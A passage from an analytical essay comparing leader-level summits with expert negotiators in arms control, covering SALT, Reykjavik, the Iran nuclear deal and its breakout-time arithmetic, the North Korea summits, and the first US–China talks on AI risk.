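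Smith's complaint about the Moscow summit is stronger. He believed that the White House wanted the delegation to leave something for "the great men to negotiate". On 19 May 1972, Kissinger (1972) did tell him to try to finish by the 24th, and listed the number of submarines and the definition of a heavy missile among the open questions. But in Moscow, Nixon reopened the silo formula, whose wording specialists had nearly finished. After the summit, Smith asked the White House for a paper setting out exactly what it had agreed on submarines, and it took five drafts to produce one that made sense.

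Kissinger replied in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that critics exaggerated how much he did alone. By his estimate, the official negotiators and the agencies behind them did at least 90 percent of the work on SALT. An interagency panel on arms control met more than fifty times in Nixon's first term, and most of the options Kissinger discussed with Dobrynin came from its work. The two men stepped in only when the delegations, or the American agencies, were deadlocked. Nixon then chose an option, and Kissinger negotiated it.

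This is a good argument for letting a president break deadlocks, but Nixon could have chosen an option and told Smith about it. Kissinger defended the secrecy by arguing that the agencies took reasonable positions while they did not know about the channel, because none wanted the blame for a failure. Once they found out, they took extreme positions and left him to make the concessions. That advantage could last only until someone discovered the secret, and Kissinger himself called the arrangement "not a precedent for the future". Garrity and Mahan found another motive in the recordings. Nixon badly wanted the credit for an agreement and feared that Smith and the State Department would take it.

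Members of Smith's delegation disagreed about the back channel. Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative, told GBH that back channels could be useful but criticised Kissinger's negotiations in the last days. General Royal Allison considered the channel dangerous and personally offensive. Krepon concluded in Arms Control Wonk (2012) that the secrecy "did not produce better outcomes" and contributed to a backlash in Congress.

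Specialists wrote most of the ABM Treaty, the more durable of the two agreements. It allowed each country two defence sites, later reduced to one. American delegates persuaded their reluctant Soviet counterparts to ban space-based and other mobile defences that did not yet exist. Smith recalled an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union could have 12,000 interceptors by 1975, whereas the amended treaty limited it to 100.

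The talks also survived a serious crisis shortly before the summit, when Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The White House told Smith to prepare for a break in negotiations, but the Soviet delegates carried on as before. Smith concluded that Moscow wanted the agreement badly enough to overlook the attack. Kissinger added that the Soviet leaders needed a summit to balance Nixon's recent visit to Beijing. Their interest in the result protected the talks, whereas in 1968 the invasion of Czechoslovakia had led Johnson to abandon them.

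### Vladivostok and SALT II

The unequal submarine limits in SALT I drew opposition in Washington. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to demand equal limits in any future treaty, and several officials who had worked on SALT I lost their posts. Gerald Ford therefore needed equal limits when he met Brezhnev near Vladivostok in November 1974. The two leaders agreed that each country could have 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. To reach this agreement, Brezhnev gave up his demand to count American aircraft based in Europe, and Ford accepted that the Soviet Union would keep its heavy missiles.

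Specialists were badly placed to make this political bargain. The two forces were so different that no calculation could prove them equal, and each leader had to overrule people at home who wanted more. According to the Defense Department, James Schlesinger, Ford's defence secretary, believed that SALT had to correct the Soviet advantage in throw weight, the total weight a missile can carry. Equal numbers of launchers did not correct it. Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control* describes meetings at which officials pressed Kissinger to make demands that Moscow would never accept.

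The leaders had expected their officials to finish a treaty within about a year. It took until June 1979, mainly because of two weapons that the agreement had not clearly covered:

- **Cruise missiles** are small pilotless aircraft. The written record of the Vladivostok deal counted air-launched missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. Moscow took this to include cruise missiles, while Washington said it meant only ballistic ones.
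- **The Backfire** was a new Soviet bomber. American analysts thought it could reach the United States under some conditions, such as refuelling in the air. Moscow said it was a medium-range aircraft and should not count.

Estimates of the Soviet Backfire bomber's range depended on its altitude, speed and load, and on whether it had to return home. Specialists could make these estimates, but they could not say how a treaty should treat a bomber that might fly either one-way or return missions.

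Politics also caused much of the delay. Kissinger came close to a compromise in January 1976, but the Pentagon opposed it and Ronald Reagan was challenging Ford for the Republican nomination. In March 1977 the new president, Jimmy Carter, proposed much deeper cuts. Brezhnev, who had made difficult concessions at Vladivostok, angrily rejected them.

The final treaty counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles towards the limit of 1,320 and postponed most other questions about cruise missiles. Brezhnev dealt with the Backfire bomber outside the treaty, giving Carter a written assurance that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Senate did not vote on the treaty, but both governments broadly observed its limits. According to a document held by the Aerospace Corporation, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1986 and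 announced that SALT would no longer determine the size of American forces.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty also created a permanent technical body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to handle compliance questions. Each government appointed a commissioner and a small staff of diplomats, officers and technical advisers, who usually met privately in Geneva twice a year. They wrote the procedures for dismantling old launchers and discussed any activity that looked suspicious. Under SALT II, they would also have updated the count of each country's missiles and bombers at every regular session, according to an agreed statement reproduced by Law Insider.

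One of the first cases arose in 1973, when American satellites detected new silos in Soviet missile fields. The Interim Agreement had banned new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Soviet commissioners explained that the silos were for launch control and would not hold missiles. The United States kept watching, and later evidence supported the explanation. Moscow also had complaints, including one about shelters that the Americans had put over some of their silos during construction, which blocked the view of satellites. The United States eventually changed the shelters. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was behind schedule in dismantling old launchers and agreed to hold new submarines back from sea trials until it caught up.

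Conservative critics thought this process was too lenient with Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that legal precision was self-defeating if negotiators ignored the political context. The case for the commission is that private talks allowed each government to correct a problem without admitting guilt, and that observation could often establish who was right.

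The commission did much worse in the 1980s, when relations were bad and the disputes were larger. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow it. Soviet officials said for years that it was for tracking objects in space. The commissioners could not resolve the dispute, and the Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy.

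### Reykjavik, INF and START

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. The Americans expected a short meeting to prepare for a later summit, but Gorbachev arrived with proposals for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. After the first day's talks, Reagan and his advisers reviewed the discussion and gave instructions for the evening's negotiations on nuclear arms, and a group of specialists then worked through the night.

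Nitze, by then 79, led the Americans opposite Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff. The Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik* notes that Akhromeyev, unlike Nitze, had authority to make a deal. At about two in the morning they broke off so that both could consult their superiors. When they resumed, Akhromeyev accepted equal final totals. He dropped the Soviet demand that each country halve every category of its weapons, which would have preserved existing Soviet advantages.

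By morning the group had agreed to limit each country to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. A background paper in the Reagan Library shows that negotiators in Geneva were already discussing the 1,600 figure before the summit, when the United States was proposing a limit of 7,500 weapons. The group also agreed to count a bomber carrying only gravity bombs and short-range missiles as a single warhead. Specialists had debated such details in Geneva for a year and a half. The group could settle them in one night because the groundwork existed and the people who could approve a concession were close by.

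On the second day the leaders agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe and to keep only 100 warheads each on those based elsewhere. They also discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, and even all nuclear weapons, which almost none of their experts had prepared for.

Agreement then depended on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence, partly in space. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 250* records that Gorbachev wanted both countries to give up, for ten years, their right to leave the ABM Treaty. He also wanted research on space weapons confined to the laboratory. Reagan was willing to accept a ten-year period but not the laboratory restriction. In his diary, quoted by Christopher Klein on History.com, he wrote, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell." Gorbachev had made the whole package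 conditional on the laboratory restriction, so the summit ended without an agreement.

The two delegations had never worked out what counted as a laboratory. A definition might have narrowed the gap, and in 1987 Soviet negotiators suggested technical thresholds for devices that either country could test in space. But a definition alone would not have reconciled the leaders' aims, because Reagan believed that Gorbachev's wording would kill SDI, and Gorbachev was trying to keep weapons out of space.

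The Cipher Brief's essay on Trump and Xi describes Reykjavik as a lost chance to eliminate nuclear weapons, but the summit was more productive for the specialists. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on medium-range missiles depend on SDI. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December, after negotiators had drawn up its detailed inspection rules. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) used the limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles from the overnight meeting and capped ballistic missile warheads at 4,900, according to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear security.

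| Episode | Set by leaders or their close aides | Set by experts | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glassboro, 1967 | No agreement, though Johnson pressed for technical talks | Nothing, since no talks had begun | Moscow did not accept that missile defence was dangerous |
| SALT I, 1969–1972 | The link between defensive and offensive limits; the submarine totals; the 10–15 percent limit on silos | Most of the ABM Treaty and the text of the freeze | No agreed definition of a heavy missile; no limit on MIRVs |
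| Vladivostok and SALT II, 1974–1979 | Ceilings of 2,400 and 1,320; the assurance on the Backfire | Definitions, counting rules and the limit on silo volume | Cruise missiles and the Backfire delayed the treaty, and the Senate never approved it |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | The outline of a deal on medium-range missiles | Limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles; the rule for counting bombers | The package collapsed over SDI, though INF and START later used parts of it |

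## Expert negotiators with and without political backing: Iran and North Korea

At Reykjavik, the specialists could turn to their leaders for backing. Two later negotiations, with Iran and North Korea, differed mainly in whether the experts had that backing. In the last months of the Iran talks, two scientists of cabinet rank negotiated the technical terms, and the American and Iranian presidents never met. With North Korea, the leaders met first and left the details to envoys, but the North Korean envoys could not discuss nuclear weapons. The Iran talks produced a detailed agreement in 2015, which the United States abandoned less than three years later. The talks with North Korea broke down in 2019.

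### The Oman channel

By 2011 Iran had been negotiating for years with the P5+1 (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) over its enrichment of uranium, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for bombs. Ali Akbar Salehi, who was Iran's foreign minister in 2011, complained in a 2015 interview that nobody led the group, so a single member could block a concession. The interview was translated by MEMRI, a Washington organisation that monitors Middle Eastern media.

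Oman, which had good relations with both Washington and Tehran, offered to arrange direct talks. Salehi ignored the first message, a handwritten letter from an Omani official he did not know. When a shipping executive brought him a similar message a month or two later, he replied with four demands, including recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium. The answer was encouraging, so he asked the Omanis to put the offer in an official letter, which he took to Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader.

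Khamenei's permission for the talks was essential, but it did not end resistance in the rest of the government. He distrusted the Americans but allowed the talks on the condition that they deal only with the nuclear programme and not turn into negotiation for its own sake. Salehi then needed eight months to bring the head of the Supreme National Security Council, who was running the official talks, into line.

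American officials held preparatory meetings with the Iranians in 2011 and 2012, according to Al-Monitor (2015). In March 2013 William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a more senior delegation. He said in NPR's *The Secret Talks That Led to the Negotiations With Iran* (2015) that progress would have been very difficult "in the glare of publicity". He also thought economic pressure had helped, since Iran's oil exports and the value of its currency had both fallen by half. Burns's team, which included technical experts, met the Iranians at least five times that year, ABC News (2013) reported.

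According to Salehi, the March meeting led to a letter from the sultan of Oman stating that the United States had recognised Iran's right to enrich. Burns described the American position more cautiously, telling NPR that ideally Iran would have had no enrichment at all, but that this had never been realistic.

Khamenei's office halted the channel before Iran's presidential election in June 2013. The winner, Hassan Rouhani, could hardly believe it existed when Salehi told him about it, but he decided to continue it. Rouhani and Barack Obama spoke by telephone in September. In November Iran and the six powers reached an interim agreement, which gave inspectors daily access to Iran's enrichment plants in return for modest sanctions relief. The leaders had authorised the talks and set their limits without a summit.

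### Moniz and Salehi

By early 2015 the talks on a final agreement had stalled. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, told colleagues that the technical questions were at an impasse and that the legal and political ones could not be settled until the technical ones were resolved. The main dispute was over Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment plant. Khamenei opposed the current proposal for the plant.

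Zarif's colleagues pressed Salehi, who now ran Iran's atomic energy organisation, to join the talks. He insisted that an American of equal rank come too, and within about a day Washington agreed to send Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary. Salehi told this story when Iranian officials were competing for credit, but Western officials also told The Jordan Times that the United States decided to send Moniz only after Iran announced that Salehi would attend.

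Moniz and Salehi both had technical knowledge and political rank. Moniz was a nuclear physicist who had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Salehi had a doctorate in nuclear engineering from the same university and was one of Iran's vice presidents. In the AI talks of 2026, Bessent has had political rank but no technical training.

The United States already had specialists before Moniz arrived. Nine sites run by his department had supported the negotiators throughout, he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Ernest J. Moniz*. But specialists alone could reach an impasse. Salehi described a session at which an American expert rejected the basic assumption behind Iran's calculations, then refused to disclose the American one because doing so would reveal secret methods. Salehi asked Moniz whether he had full authority to make a deal, and each man assured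 the other that he did. They talked privately for two or three hours and agreed to start again.

Salehi told his interviewer that "an expert cannot make decisions," because experts never stop challenging each other. His own authority was also limited. When discussion turned to the number of centrifuges at Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant, he asked Tehran how many it wanted.

Moniz recalled that he and Salehi needed no more than two sessions to conclude that their countries' essential requirements were compatible. He explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Faith still strong in Iran nuclear deal* (2016) that the United States needed a "breakout time" of at least a year and lasting inspections, while Iran needed to keep a peaceful nuclear programme. Obama had told Moniz which two or three results he had to get and let him decide how to get them, whereas James Fisk had sought such guidance in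 Geneva in 1958 and received none.

### How the terms added up to a year

Breakout time is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it went at what Moniz called "a full sprint". About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon needs about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the proportion by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU).

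Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU, according to a paper by the former nuclear inspector Olli Heinonen for the Washington Institute. An IR-1, Iran's basic centrifuge, performs up to 1 SWU a year, so about 5,000 of them would need a year. The Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, calculated that the 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running in October 2015 would need 6.8 months.

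Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium much faster if it started with partly enriched uranium, because most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning. *Coming Up Short*, a blog post with a simplified model, assumes that a bomb requires about 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent. Producing that much takes about 4,700 separative work units (SWU), and raising it to weapons grade takes only 1,000 more. A country with 1,000 kilograms of this uranium in storage has thus already done more than four fifths of the work.

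Before the agreement, Iran had about 12,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to Moniz. About 10,000 of its more than 19,000 installed centrifuges were running, according to the think tank FPRI (2015). The agreement allowed 300 kilograms, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, and 5,060 working IR-1 centrifuges. The table applies the blog's figures to each limit separately and then to both together, assuming each centrifuge produces 1 separative work unit (SWU) a year.

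| Centrifuges running | Enriched uranium in storage | Work still to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 kg or more | 1,000 SWU | 1.2 months |
| 5,060 | 1,000 kg or more | 1,000 SWU | 2.4 months |
| 10,000 | 300 kg | 4,290 SWU | 5.1 months |
| 5,060 | 300 kg | 4,290 SWU | 10.2 months |

Iran would also need time to rearrange its centrifuges to make weapons-grade material, which brings the last figure close to a year. The same delay probably explains why American officials estimated the pre-deal breakout time at two months or more, rather than one month.

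Roughly halving the number of centrifuges would by itself have gained the United States little more than a month. The limit on stored uranium would have gained about four months, and the two limits together gained nine. A diplomat who bargained over each number separately could easily have conceded too much for the cut in centrifuges.

The negotiators could also trade one limit against the other. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), storing more uranium but running fewer centrifuges can leave the breakout time unchanged. If Iran had given up its last 300 kilograms of stored uranium, it could have run about 6,700 centrifuges with the same breakout time. Moniz said that in his bargaining with Salehi, Iran could do less in one area and more in another, as long as the breakout time was still one year. Salehi could then take home a programme that suited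 his technical and political needs.

The unfinished reactor at Arak was a separate problem because it could have produced plutonium, another material for bombs. Iran agreed to fill the core with cement, build a redesigned reactor that would make about a tenth as much plutonium, and send the spent fuel abroad for as long as the reactor operated. These terms let the United States block Iran's plutonium route to a bomb while Iran kept a research reactor.

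Critics questioned the one-year figure. One of them, Kuperman, called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave some 14,000 spare centrifuges in storage during a breakout. According to a reply published by Brookings, Iran would indeed use them, but installing and balancing thousands of centrifuges takes considerable time. *Coming Up Short* allows for about 340 additional centrifuges a month and still estimates a breakout time of nearly a year.

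A more serious limitation is that breakout time covers only producing the material for a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* notes that building a working weapon would take several more months or longer, and that Iran was more likely to use a secret plant than to break out openly. The agreement therefore also let inspectors monitor Iran's uranium supply for 25 years and its manufacture of centrifuges for 20. Physicists could calculate whether a set of limits gave the United States a year's warning, but Obama had to decide whether a year was long enough to respond, and he had done so before Moniz joined the talks.

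### From Singapore to Hanoi

Donald Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, met in Singapore on 12 June 2018. In a joint statement about a page long, they promised better relations, efforts towards a lasting peace and the recovery of soldiers' remains from the Korean War. The statement also committed North Korea to work towards "complete denuclearization", but did not define that term or set a date.

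Stephen Biegun, who became the American envoy two months later, recalled in Arms Control Today's *Negotiating With North Korea* (2021) that North Korean diplomats had told his predecessors for years that anything was possible if the two leaders could agree. Trump tested the claim, and Biegun then had to turn the leaders' general promises into a detailed plan.

The two governments understood the promises differently. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, Kim wanted the United States to stop military exercises with South Korea and withdraw nuclear forces based on or near the peninsula before North Korea took steps towards denuclearisation. He also wanted a treaty formally ending the Korean War.

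On 18 January 2019 the White House announced a second summit for the end of February, which left about six weeks to prepare. Biegun's delegation included scientists from the Energy Department, missile experts and specialists in sanctions and international law. He never saw a scientist or a military officer on the North Korean side. The two teams spent nearly a week together in Hanoi before the leaders arrived. The North Koreans offered creative ideas for exchanges between the two peoples, but they had no authority to discuss denuclearisation. Soon after the summit, Biegun said at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that Kim alone controlled that issue.

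The North Korean negotiators said that Kim would bring Trump a "big present" if the United States agreed in advance to lift all sanctions, but they would not say what the present was.

Kim's present was an offer to dismantle Yongbyon, North Korea's best-known nuclear complex. North Korean officials later said they had also offered a permanent halt to nuclear and missile tests and had asked for only some United Nations sanctions to be lifted. Biegun said the request covered practically all UN sanctions except those on dealings with the weapons programme itself. Trump urged Kim to "go bigger", according to a State Department official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Hanoi Summit Ends Abruptly* (2019). Kim did not, and the leaders left on 28 February without signing anything.

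Biegun objected that Yongbyon was only part of the weapons programme, so North Korea could have kept producing weapons elsewhere after the sanctions ended. The two leaders had no agreed estimate of how much of the programme Yongbyon represented, or of how much sanctions relief would be a fair exchange. Moniz and Salehi spent about five months on such questions.

### Whether the format was to blame

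Biegun blamed North Korean tactics. He thought Kim's officials saved their offer for Trump because they believed he was desperate for a deal. If so, negotiators with a proper mandate could have discovered the gap between the two sides weeks earlier, and the leaders could have narrowed it or postponed the summit. Biegun had a reason to favor this explanation, since he led the American team.

Another explanation may be that the two governments wanted incompatible things. The United States was flexible about the pace but insisted that North Korea eventually give up all its nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that Kim regarded those weapons as the ultimate deterrent and expected the world to accept them in time. If that was his view, he had no reason to send scientists to discuss disarmament, and their absence resulted from the disagreement rather than causing it.

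Later events support this view. Just after the summit, USIP (2019), a US government-funded institute that studies conflict, asked what chance lower officials had if the leaders could not agree. *There's a Silver Lining in the Clouds Over the North Korea Negotiations*, a commentary from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, expressed hope that the summit's failure would lead to better working-level talks. Biegun got another round of talks in Stockholm in October 2019, but according to Herald Business, the North Koreans again lacked authority to discuss denuclearisation.

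Trump wanted to meet Kim again in 2026, but North Korea wanted him to drop the demand that it disarm first, as Hindustan Times' *Will Donald Trump get to meet Kim Jong Un again?* (2026) reported. American experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump-Kim summit unlikely in near future amid N. Korean demands* (2026) considered a meeting unlikely for much the same reason.

The American and Iranian positions had once looked incompatible too, because Washington opposed any enrichment and Tehran insisted on it. A deal became possible because Washington was willing to accept some enrichment, which was a decision for the president. Moniz and Salehi found common ground quickly, but only after their governments had settled this larger question. They also had an easier task, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to give up.

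The format may have mattered more for a smaller agreement. Biegun wanted North Korea to stop all production at the start and was prepared to negotiate later steps. Kim was prepared to close Yongbyon. An interim agreement like the 2013 one with Iran, which exchanged partial limits for partial relief, was at least conceivable. Negotiators who were allowed to discuss Yongbyon could have worked out what its closure was worth. But they would still have needed Trump to accept a partial deal and Kim to accept much less relief than he had asked for, and there is little evidence that either would have.

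### Why the United States left the Iran deal

The Iran agreement was 159 pages long and had the support of both countries' leaders. Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with its limits.

Two years earlier, Moniz had remarked that most criticisms of the agreement were about what it did not cover. It left out Iran's missiles, its support for the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah and its part in the Syrian war, and he worried that these issues could eventually damage the agreement. Both governments had chosen to negotiate only about the nuclear programme, which left American opponents with grievances that the agreement did not settle. A broader deal might have lasted longer, but it would have been much harder to negotiate.

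The agreement also had weak support in Washington. Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed it in 2015. Obama made it a political commitment rather than a treaty, which would have needed Senate approval, so his successor could leave on his own authority. Even a treaty would not have been entirely safe, since George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. The experts' work could not make up for the lack of domestic approval, which Putnam called ratification.

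After the American withdrawal, Iran built much better centrifuges. *Coming Up Short* estimates that a new agreement removing every centrifuge and all enriched uranium would now give a breakout time of only six or seven months. Each of the newer centrifuges does about six times as much work as an IR-1, and in 2025 Iran was installing them at about three times the rate used in the paper's model for 2015. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because attacks have damaged Iran's centrifuge factories and nobody outside the country knows how many machines remain.

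A war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026. That June, negotiators in Switzerland agreed to set up four working groups, including ones on nuclear affairs and monitoring, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran, US Conclude Technical Talks; Four Working Groups to Be Formed* (2026). Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by 4 December the two governments were holding no significant negotiations. Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade before any meeting, and American officials refused to make concessions just to get a meeting.

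## The first US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2024

When American and Chinese officials first met about AI in 2024, both presidents had approved the talks. That put the officials in a better position than the North Korean envoys of 2019, who had no authority to discuss the main subject of their talks. But the American and Chinese governments had described the purpose of the AI talks differently from the start.

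### Woodside

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House, they saw a need for talks between their governments to address the risks of advanced AI systems. Xinhua reported only that a government dialogue on AI was among the areas where they would cooperate more. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published before the talks began, compared the two versions and warned that the dialogue could turn into a ritual exchange of grievances. In earlier US–China discussions, "AI" had meant anything from face-swapping apps to autonomous weapons, so officials would first have to choose a subject.

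Brookings named two disputes that could derail the talks. China objected to American export controls on chips, which the Biden administration would not negotiate, and American officials objected to China's use of AI for domestic surveillance. Brookings also suggested an easy first result, a common understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. The export controls came up in Geneva, and surveillance probably did too. A year after Woodside, the presidents announced something close to the nuclear understanding.

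AI was the slowest of three Woodside agreements to lead to a meeting. The two countries' top generals spoke by telephone in December and military officials met in January, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), and talks on fentanyl were also under way before the AI delegations met. The AI talks went ahead only after Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed to them in Beijing in April 2024, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

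### Geneva

The delegations met in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024 and talked for seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, The Japan Times reported. Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that US policies were not up for negotiation.

Tarun Chhabra, who was responsible for technology and national security on the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. They brought officials from their own institutions and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates chatbots. The Communist Party's central office for foreign affairs also took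 part, according to the Chinese account translated by Geopolitechs.

The two governments issued no joint statement. The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, which also appeared in English in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

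| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Global rules | Build global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Agree a framework and standards, with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on Chinese AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open as part of managing competition | Carry out what the two presidents agreed in San Francisco |

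Watson did not explain which misuse she meant (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, Associated Press). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests her concerns were surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

American writers mostly blame China's choice of delegates for the lack of progress. Singer wrote that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander think this mismatch shifted the discussion towards politics and trade. Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations for the Biden administration, complained that Beijing had sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*.

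The lists of participants make the contrast less sharp. At least three of the Chinese agencies dealt with technology, and the Cyberspace Administration had more experience regulating AI models than any American agency. But China sent about nine people from six agencies, so most of the agencies can have sent only one or two. The delegation leaders' jobs differed more clearly, since Chhabra and Center worked on technology while Yang worked on relations with the United States.

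According to Geopolitechs, Beijing chose Yang's department because it saw the talks as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. If so, each delegation suited the dialogue that its own side had described after Woodside, China through Xinhua and the United States through the White House.

The Americans didn't keep to technical risks either, since they raised China's misuse of AI. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the meeting as focused on military applications, but neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry. The Japan Times reported that officials told each other they feared a nuclear war started by a computer, but the people who run nuclear command systems were apparently not there to answer questions.

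Two Chinese scholars blamed Washington. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Li Haidong of China Foreign Affairs University argued that the United States uses AI as a weapon to preserve its lead and hold back China. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences noted that, before the meeting, an American official had accused China of using AI in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies. Reuters had also reported that month that Washington was considering restricting China's access to the most advanced AI models. Lü took the remarks and the report as signs that American hardliners would not change their minds.

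Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper, and its experts rarely criticize Beijing, but their complaint explains why the Chinese delegation would not leave export controls to another forum. Officials from the Commerce Department, which was limiting China's access to advanced chips, attended the meeting. From Beijing's point of view, the Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of a technology while trying to stop China from developing it. RSIS concluded soon after the meeting that the two countries could not fully separate AI from the rest of their relationship.

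Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was more positive about the Geneva talks than most outside critics. He wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the session produced no significant results but identified critical risks that needed more work. Geopolitechs reported that the two governments later agreed to hold a second round, but it never took place.

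### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan called this their first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI, and recalled that it took more than a year to negotiate.

Sullivan gave two reasons for the delay. Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, he said, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, an agreement with Washington would reveal a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Sullivan had an interest in stressing how hard his achievement had been, but other evidence supports his first reason. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel thinks China may see ambitious American proposals on AI as a covert attempt to contain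 it, and that it hesitates to offer the openness that arms control requires. China also had far fewer nuclear weapons to disclose. RSIS cited a January 2024 estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads and 3,708 American ones.

The Lima sentence did not address those numbers. When a reporter asked whether it might lead to arms control, Sullivan distinguished arms control from risk reduction, according to the White House transcript. Arms control is about how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, whereas risk reduction covers ways of avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. This distinction may be why Beijing could approve the sentence just four months after refusing another round of nuclear arms control talks. Beijing blamed that refusal on American arms sales to Taiwan, but Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, suspected other reasons,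 partly because earlier official and unofficial talks had been so disappointing.

MacCarthy and Schonander's view, that the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce a policy each already had, seems at odds with Sullivan's account. If China had never planned to let a machine launch its missiles, it is unclear why agreeing to say so took a year. The setting was probably the hardest thing to agree on. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had refused that autumn to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Beijing then accepted much the same principle beside an American president, so its objection in Seoul was probably to the forum or to the rest of the document. Sullivan would not speculate about why China had moved, saying only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

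The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could honour it and still let AI interpret radar warnings, select targets or recommend a strike. It does not define human control, so an officer with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation might count. It also gives neither country a way to inspect the other's systems and does not mention conventional weapons. Turning it into a rule would take much more drafting. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to aisafetychina. He would like the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines and to bring in Russia, Britain and France.

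The agreement does not bind later presidents either. Asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not."

He told reporters that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and that he was more worried that two nuclear powers could not agree on anything about nuclear weapons or AI. The statement was useful mainly as a starting point, so it was more important that somebody continue the work.

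### Who can claim the credit

People who want leaders to handle AI can point out that Woodside led to the Geneva meeting and that the only agreed text came out of a summit. The timing of that summit may also have helped. Biden had two months left in office, so officials who wanted him and Xi to announce something together could not wait for a later meeting.

Xi complained about export controls in Lima, as his officials had in Geneva, and Biden defended the controls. The two men still announced the sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so the complaint alone does not explain why the Geneva talks produced no text. Neither government had expected to agree on a text in Geneva, whereas the leaders had a finished sentence to approve in Lima.

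People who prefer technical talks can reply that officials spent a year working on the sentence and the presidents only had to say it. They can also argue that Geneva was a poor test of what specialists can do, since the delegations met only once and only to exchange views. Moniz and Salehi needed several months for a narrower subject, and both knew what their governments wanted.

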